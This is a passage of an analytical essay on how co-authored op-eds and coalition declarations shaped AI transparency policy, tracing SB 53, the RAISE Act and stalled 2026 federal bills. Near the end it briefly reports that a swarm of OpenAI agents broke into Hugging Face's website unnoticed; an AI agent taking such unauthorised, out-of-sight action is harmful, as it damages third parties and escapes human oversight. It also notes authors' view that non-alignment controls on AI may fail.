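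The other six are mostly about policy. The authors say that nobody has solved alignment and that today's AI should not control critical systems. They want governments to have their own experts to follow the industry, and to watch for rapid AI progress that companies keep secret. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. For transparency, they want the law to make frontier developers disclose their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to examine systems during training and at the end of it. Kokotajlo's earlier op-ed with Ball left out both the legal requirement and the audits.

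This avoids the hodgepodge because nobody has to adopt half of the other side's theory. The authors agree about the years before strong AGI and about what would follow if it came soon, but they leave open whether it will. They usually note their disagreements next to the relevant points. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland give 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. They also think alignment will be essential by then because they expect other ways of controlling AI to fail, while Narayanan and Kapoor have more faith in those controls.

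The essay is closer to an adversarial collaboration than the Time op-ed is, although it had no arbiter and its authors ran no test. Its weakness as advice to legislators is that it states what "should be required" without specifying which developers a law should cover or what should happen to one that broke it.

### The shared forecasts a year later

The forecast about science looks most likely to be wrong. All six authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Six months before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needs 49. People chose that problem and supplied the program that scored the answers, so the authors could fairly say that the system had not worked independently. But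 by late 2026 AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics, which is harder to reconcile with the forecast. The authors may have been thinking of laboratory science, but they made no exception for mathematics.

Their forecast about benchmarks looks safer. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best human experts on every test that the leading companies were then reporting. One of those tests is Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported that the best model scored 8 per cent. Later models have scored several times higher. The predictions about booking flights and the arrival of strong AGI run to 2029, so it is too early to judge them.

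Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team arrived at the same forecast about science from very different theories. Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow progress because of obstacles in the outside world. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" about early 2029. Since April, they had moved their median dates for strong AGI back by two to four years, partly because of what had happened in the meantime. Both sides were reading the same benchmarks and news, so if recent events mislead them in the same direction, their agreement does little to confirm the forecast.

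An earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament also brought superforecasters together with AI specialists. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to benchmark results that later occurred.

A wrong forecast about science would do little damage to the essay's policy proposals. The authors chose them because they made sense on either view, and if AI is advancing faster than both sides expected, the public has more reason to want to know what developers are building. But the forecast would mislead a legislator about when to act if she concluded from the essay that she could wait until 2029.

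### A pairing by party

Ball wrote his next joint op-ed with a Democrat, Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's White House adviser on AI. *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.* (2026) appeared in the New York Times on 4 May. By then Ball had served in the Trump White House, where he was the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Ball and Buchanan began by saying that they belonged to different parties and had served different presidents, then argued that AI already posed immediate risks to national security for which the country had no strong plan.

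Ball and Buchanan asked for tighter export controls on advanced AI chips and mandatory safety audits of frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile reply, quotes their request that Congress "mandate audits of A.I. developers' safety claims and processes". The auditors would be "independent expert bodies overseen by the government".

In 2024 Ball wanted a couple of years of self-governance, distrusted government inspectors, and hoped for a network of private evaluators. The 2026 proposal keeps the private evaluators, but Congress would require their work and the government would supervise it. Ball had moved some way towards what Kokotajlo and Labenz had wanted from him. That shift was probably the most informative part of the article for a legislator who remembered his opposition to SB 1047.

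Buchanan's support for chip controls was much less surprising. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalls that research published in 2020 convinced him and others about to join the Biden administration that computing power was crucial to AI.

Co-authors from different parties show a legislator something different from co-authors who disagree about AI. Ball and Buchanan wrote that they "disagree on plenty", but both regarded advanced AI as an urgent danger. A legislator can infer from their joint byline that people in both parties might defend a vote for audits, but she learns less about how someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated would react. Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about regulation itself, so their agreement was better evidence of whether both camps could accept the proposal and revealed less about party politics. Relying on party labels is also risky, because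 the local officials in Pereira's experiment responded no better to a Republican and a Democrat together than to the other party's name alone.

The Dossier argues that the agreement proved nothing because both men had an interest in the outcome. The op-ed disclosed that Buchanan was an outside adviser to Anthropic, and one of its main examples was the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to find software vulnerabilities. The Dossier also describes audits as a "moat" that large companies can afford and small ones can't. The conflict of interest is a fair point, because two people's agreement is weak evidence for a proposal if they would have signed for reasons unrelated to its merits.

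The reply is weaker on Ball. Its evidence of his interest is that his rhetoric resembles Anthropic's positions and that his think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, had defended the company in its dispute with the Pentagon. The worry about small firms also depends on whom the law would cover. The reply's example is a startup with seven engineers, and a rule about frontier models would not cover that startup unless it trained one.

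### A declaration with hundreds of signatories

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists far more names. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised it, and the institute's copy of the declaration (2026) gives the dates of a meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January. About 90 people attended without knowing who else would be there, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026). A coalition had already spent months on the text. Particle News' *Broad Coalition Unveils Pro-Human AI Declaration Calling for Human Control* names a national teachers' union, Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the coalition's members.

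The institute released the declaration on 4 March with support from more than 40 organisations and about 90 individuals. The website now lists 908 people and 313 organisations, including Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that the organisers deliberately left out industry leaders such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. But Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who went on to run Microsoft's AI division, signed it.

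The declaration has 33 principles under five headings. Some are concrete enough to form the basis of a bill. The signatories want criminal penalties for executives responsible for banned systems aimed at children, and pre-release testing of chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. They would also prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Other principles would be hard for anyone to oppose, such as that developers should prioritise "solving real problems and creating authentic value". The text does not define superintelligence or specify who would decide that scientists agree. Intelligibberish suggests that this vagueness may have been necessary to form such a broad coalition.

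Someone who signs 33 principles may care strongly about three of them and merely tolerate the rest. Most of the signatories also joined after the wording was final, so their signatures show that they could accept the text but not that they bargained over it. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American trade union federation, made its position clearer in a supplemental statement, where it supported the "spirit" of the principles, added eight demands on behalf of workers, and refused to treat AI adoption as inevitable.

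The signatories' disagreements are also mostly about subjects other than AI. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy describes attending the New Orleans conference, where the organisers spoke of a range from "Bernie to Bannon". She had never met 97 per cent of the people in the room, but she writes that they all shared the same values about how to govern AI. This is the problem of hand-picked partners again, since the institute had brought together people who were opponents on almost everything except the subject of the declaration. A legislator can learn from the declaration that concern about AI extends across American politics, but not what critics of regulation would accept.

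The declaration has resources that two op-ed writers lack. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026) announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million, already running in five states. The declaration's website also cites a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 80 per cent preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, and 10 per cent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The question offered no option in between, such as the limited transparency rules that Ball and Kokotajlo had proposed.

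### How the texts compare

The co-authors who were most open about their differences proposed the least that a legislator could copy into a bill. Ball and Buchanan made the narrowest request.

| Text | Who drafted it | What it asks for | Disagreements in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time op-ed, 2024 | Ball and Kokotajlo | Four transparency measures, by law or voluntary commitment | Mentioned but not listed |
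| Asterisk essay, 2025 | Carlini, with rewriting by all the authors | General aims, including required disclosure and independent audits | Stated beside many of the points |
| New York Times op-ed, 2026 | Ball and Buchanan | Audits mandated by Congress and tighter chip export controls | Acknowledged in general terms |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026 | A coalition of organisations, before most signatories joined | 33 principles, from a ban on superintelligence to data rights | None in the main text, but one union body added its own statement |

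## What became of the proposals, and where the tactic falls short

Of the four measures in the Time op-ed, whistleblower protection came closest to becoming law in the form that Ball and Kokotajlo wanted. State legislators weakened capability notices and safety cases, and left out model specs. Congress discussed more ambitious bills in 2026 but had passed none by the November elections.

### The state laws

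California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and puts most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's yearly outside audit. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

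SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. As in SB 1047, reports of danger are protected even if the company has broken no law. But SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, while SB 1047 would have protected the whole workforce, including contractors. A software engineer who found a hidden test result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although Ball had considered whistleblower protection the one indispensable measure.

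SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and to say what part outside evaluators played. It does not require safety cases, in which developers would have to argue that the model is safe. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had called for more openness about safety cases because these show how a developer justifies its decisions.

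The capability notice lost its main purpose. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public to hear about a major advance while the model was still in development, but SB 53's public reports come out when a company releases a model. For models used only internally, companies send summaries of their risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public doesn't see them. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quoted the policy analyst Dave Kasten, who pointed out that Anthropic had used its Mythos model for about a month before the federal government knew of it. This is close to the situation the op-ed warned about.

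Publishing a model spec is still voluntary, an option the op-ed left open, and companies don't always keep voluntary promises. Google and OpenAI had promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models. But Transformer found in 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI had published no such report for GPT-4.1.

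### Federal action in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets developers volunteer their models for government testing before release. Intelligence agencies run most of the programme and its details are classified, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Ball objected that the government would be testing models the public didn't know existed against standards nobody could disclose. The order gives more officials advance notice of powerful systems, but it does nothing for the public, the main group the op-ed was meant to keep informed.

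The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer describes its transparency rules as similar to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The draft would also make frontier developers hire licensed outside auditors. Under SB 315, a bill that Illinois legislators had recently passed, auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan. Auditors under the federal draft would also judge whether the plan was good enough. An aide to Trahan said the final bill would force companies to do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

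By September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that it might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Both bills went well beyond what Ball and Kokotajlo had proposed two years earlier.

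### What the op-ed contributed

SB 53 resembles the op-ed, but both drew on SB 1047. The op-ed's proposals that survived best, published safety plans and whistleblower protection, were already in that vetoed bill. Ball and Kokotajlo added capability notices, model specs and public safety cases, and legislators weakened or dropped all three. The law might well have looked much the same without the op-ed.

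The op-ed may have influenced the California Report, which Newsom requested in September 2024, before the op-ed came out, and which appeared in final form in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues recommend public disclosure, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. Their 145 references do not include the op-ed, and neither Ball nor Kokotajlo is among the named reviewers of the draft. They do cite "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter by current and former employees of AI companies, which Kokotajlo signed with people on his own side. More than 60 people and organisations also commented on the draft without public attribution, so the two men's views may have reached the report that way. A legislative bill analysis crediting the op-ed, or a statement from SB 53's author, would be stronger evidence of influence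 than any resemblance between the proposals.

Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 1047, also wrote the 2025 bill, which at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing resources. He added the transparency duties in July, after the governor's experts published their report. This sequence suggests that Wiener's persistence and the experts mattered more than an outside article.

Companies were also becoming easier to persuade. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published the same month, Anthropic proposed that the largest developers publish their safety plans, summarise their tests when they release a model, and face legal penalties for lying about compliance. Anthropic said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar plans, so such a law would have required little new of them. SB 53 is closer to this proposal than to the op-ed, since both the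 bill and the proposal tie disclosure to a model's release and neither mentions model specs. Company support may better explain how the bill passed than why Wiener wrote it.

The models had also become more capable. By June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues had reported that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test in their field. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. These developments gave legislators who had thought SB 1047 premature a reason to reconsider, whether or not they had read any op-eds.

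Ball describes his own change of mind similarly. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said he was only "moderately opposed" to SB 1047 after its late amendments. He still objected to its liability rules and its use of computing power to decide which models it covered. About a month after those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and he concluded that superhuman coding or mathematics was near. The release came a month before the op-ed, so it may help explain both why he signed the op-ed and why he later backed SB 53.

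But he also credited "reaching mutual understanding with people who were behind SB 1047", which is the best evidence that the conversations behind the op-ed mattered, although he did not name the article in that answer. He added that SB 53 still used a computing threshold despite his "best efforts", which suggests he was pressing for changes to the bill directly. The op-ed may have been one product of a wider reconciliation that had more effect than the article itself.

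### Agreement on the first step only

Ball and Kokotajlo hoped for different things from transparency, so a critic could object that opponents can agree only on the mildest measure and will split again over the next one. Ball told 80,000 Hours that government could do small things now but should not take "big ambitious steps" before it understood the technology better. He feared that early rules would lock in a bad arrangement, perhaps by harming open-source AI. He hoped open-source AI would stop a few companies from becoming too powerful. In 2026 he opposed even Trump's voluntary testing order because he thought it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime".

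Kokotajlo replies that transparency is a step toward stronger rules, and later bills partly support him. Obernolte and Trahan combined audits with transparency rules like those already in state law, and Ball himself, in his op-ed with Buchanan, asked Congress to mandate audits.

Yet much of the pressure in 2026 came from accidents and whistleblowers rather than routine disclosure. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at first no one noticed. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other advocacy groups cited that summer's incidents and several whistleblower accounts in a letter to Senate leaders. They wrote that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. The whistleblower accounts support the case for the op-ed's fourth measure, whether or not SB 53 protected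 the people who gave them.

If Kokotajlo's reply is right and transparency does lead to stronger rules, a committed opponent of regulation has a good reason not to sign the next joint op-ed.

### Shared alarm and rival coalitions

Political opponents can share a fear of AI and still disagree about who should act on it. On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke at a conference in Washington organised by the Future of Life Institute. Both warned that AI could be catastrophic and that its makers had too much power, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026). Sanders wanted Congress to act and promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Bannon thought legislation would take too long and preferred an executive order from Trump, who had dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" the day before. The two therefore had no joint proposal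 for Congress to vote on.

The House members who opened the conference were also divided. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar drew loud applause for proposing a ban on systems too powerful for humans to control, but Janssen thought it unclear how the event would lead to action. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said the same week that Congress might need to impose guardrails, but ruled out a moratorium on AI development.

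A joint op-ed can avoid this problem because its authors have to agree on a remedy before they publish. Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on four measures, though they left open whether government should make any of them compulsory. Sanders and Bannon appeared on stage together without agreeing on a remedy. Their appearance could still help put AI on the agenda, and Johnson's remarks suggest that the wider alarm was reaching Republican leaders.

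Agreement across parties is also becoming less distinctive. In *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, November 2026), Daniel Castro described two coalitions that each include Democrats and Republicans. One unites populists on the left and right who might halt data-centre construction, pause AI development or heavily tax AI companies. The other unites moderates who want to speed up adoption while funding safety research and making data centres pay their share of electricity costs. A legislator who hears only that an AI proposal is bipartisan can't tell which agenda it belongs to.

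Castro favours the second coalition, so his account of the first is an opponent's, but his distinction is still useful for choosing co-authors. A populist who wants to restrain AI companies and a moderate who wants faster adoption would tell a legislator more by signing an op-ed together than a Democrat and a Republican from the same coalition.

### When a signatory changes jobs

Ball spent five months in the White House in 2025, then worked at the Foundation for American Innovation. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a team that would help shape the company's policy on frontier AI. In 2024 he could speak as a sceptic of regulation with no AI company paying him. A legislator would now have to ask whether he supports a rule on its merits or because it is acceptable to OpenAI. Another joint op-ed with Kokotajlo would pair an OpenAI employee with a man who left the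 company because he had lost confidence in it.

It is fairest to judge a signature by the signer's position when he signed. Ball's later job at OpenAI can't have influenced his support for the 2024 proposal unless he foresaw it, and nothing suggests that he did. He also keeps the right to publish his own views on AI policy, and OpenAI did not ask to review his interview with Cognitive Revolution before its release. That makes his future opinions more credible, though readers won't know what he chooses not to write.

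One of Ball's reasons for joining echoes the op-ed. He expects AI companies to make their most important decisions about systems they are using internally, before rules that apply only at public release take effect. He concluded that he could no longer think clearly about these companies from outside. The capability notice might have left people with less need to join a company in order to understand it.

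### Votes and state law

The Great American AI Act shows how little joint authorship can settle, even when the authors are members of Congress. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have overridden state laws on AI model development for a period of three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some critics feared that it would also override child-safety laws, while some senior Republicans thought the override too narrow. House Democrats signalled that they would oppose the bill, partly because they did not want to give Republicans a victory before the elections.

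The Senate bill also stalled. In early September, sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that it was the only proposal with a chance before 2027. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by the end of the month Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill. This draft, too, would have overridden state laws, whereas ARI and its allies wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. None of the op-ed's four measures addresses this dispute, so both sides could have accepted the entire op-ed without getting any closer to agreement on state laws.

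Some supporters of regulation think the trade is worth making. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that the Obernolte–Trahan bill would start building the federal expertise that AI governance needs, and that waiting for a better bill would lose valuable time. A joint op-ed by a defender of state laws and a supporter of federal override could help here if it specified which state laws would survive, though it couldn't make party leaders schedule a vote.

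Trump's opposition is another obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked it to the lack of consensus in September. In November, Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many incoming members wanted strict rules, but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. He saw this as an opening for light-touch legislation, the kind a sceptic of regulation is most likely to co-sign. Supporters were in an easier position in California after SB 1047, because both houses had already passed a stronger bill and the governor wanted the state to act. In Washington, they would need either the signature of a president who has called the danger a hoax or a two-thirds vote in both houses.
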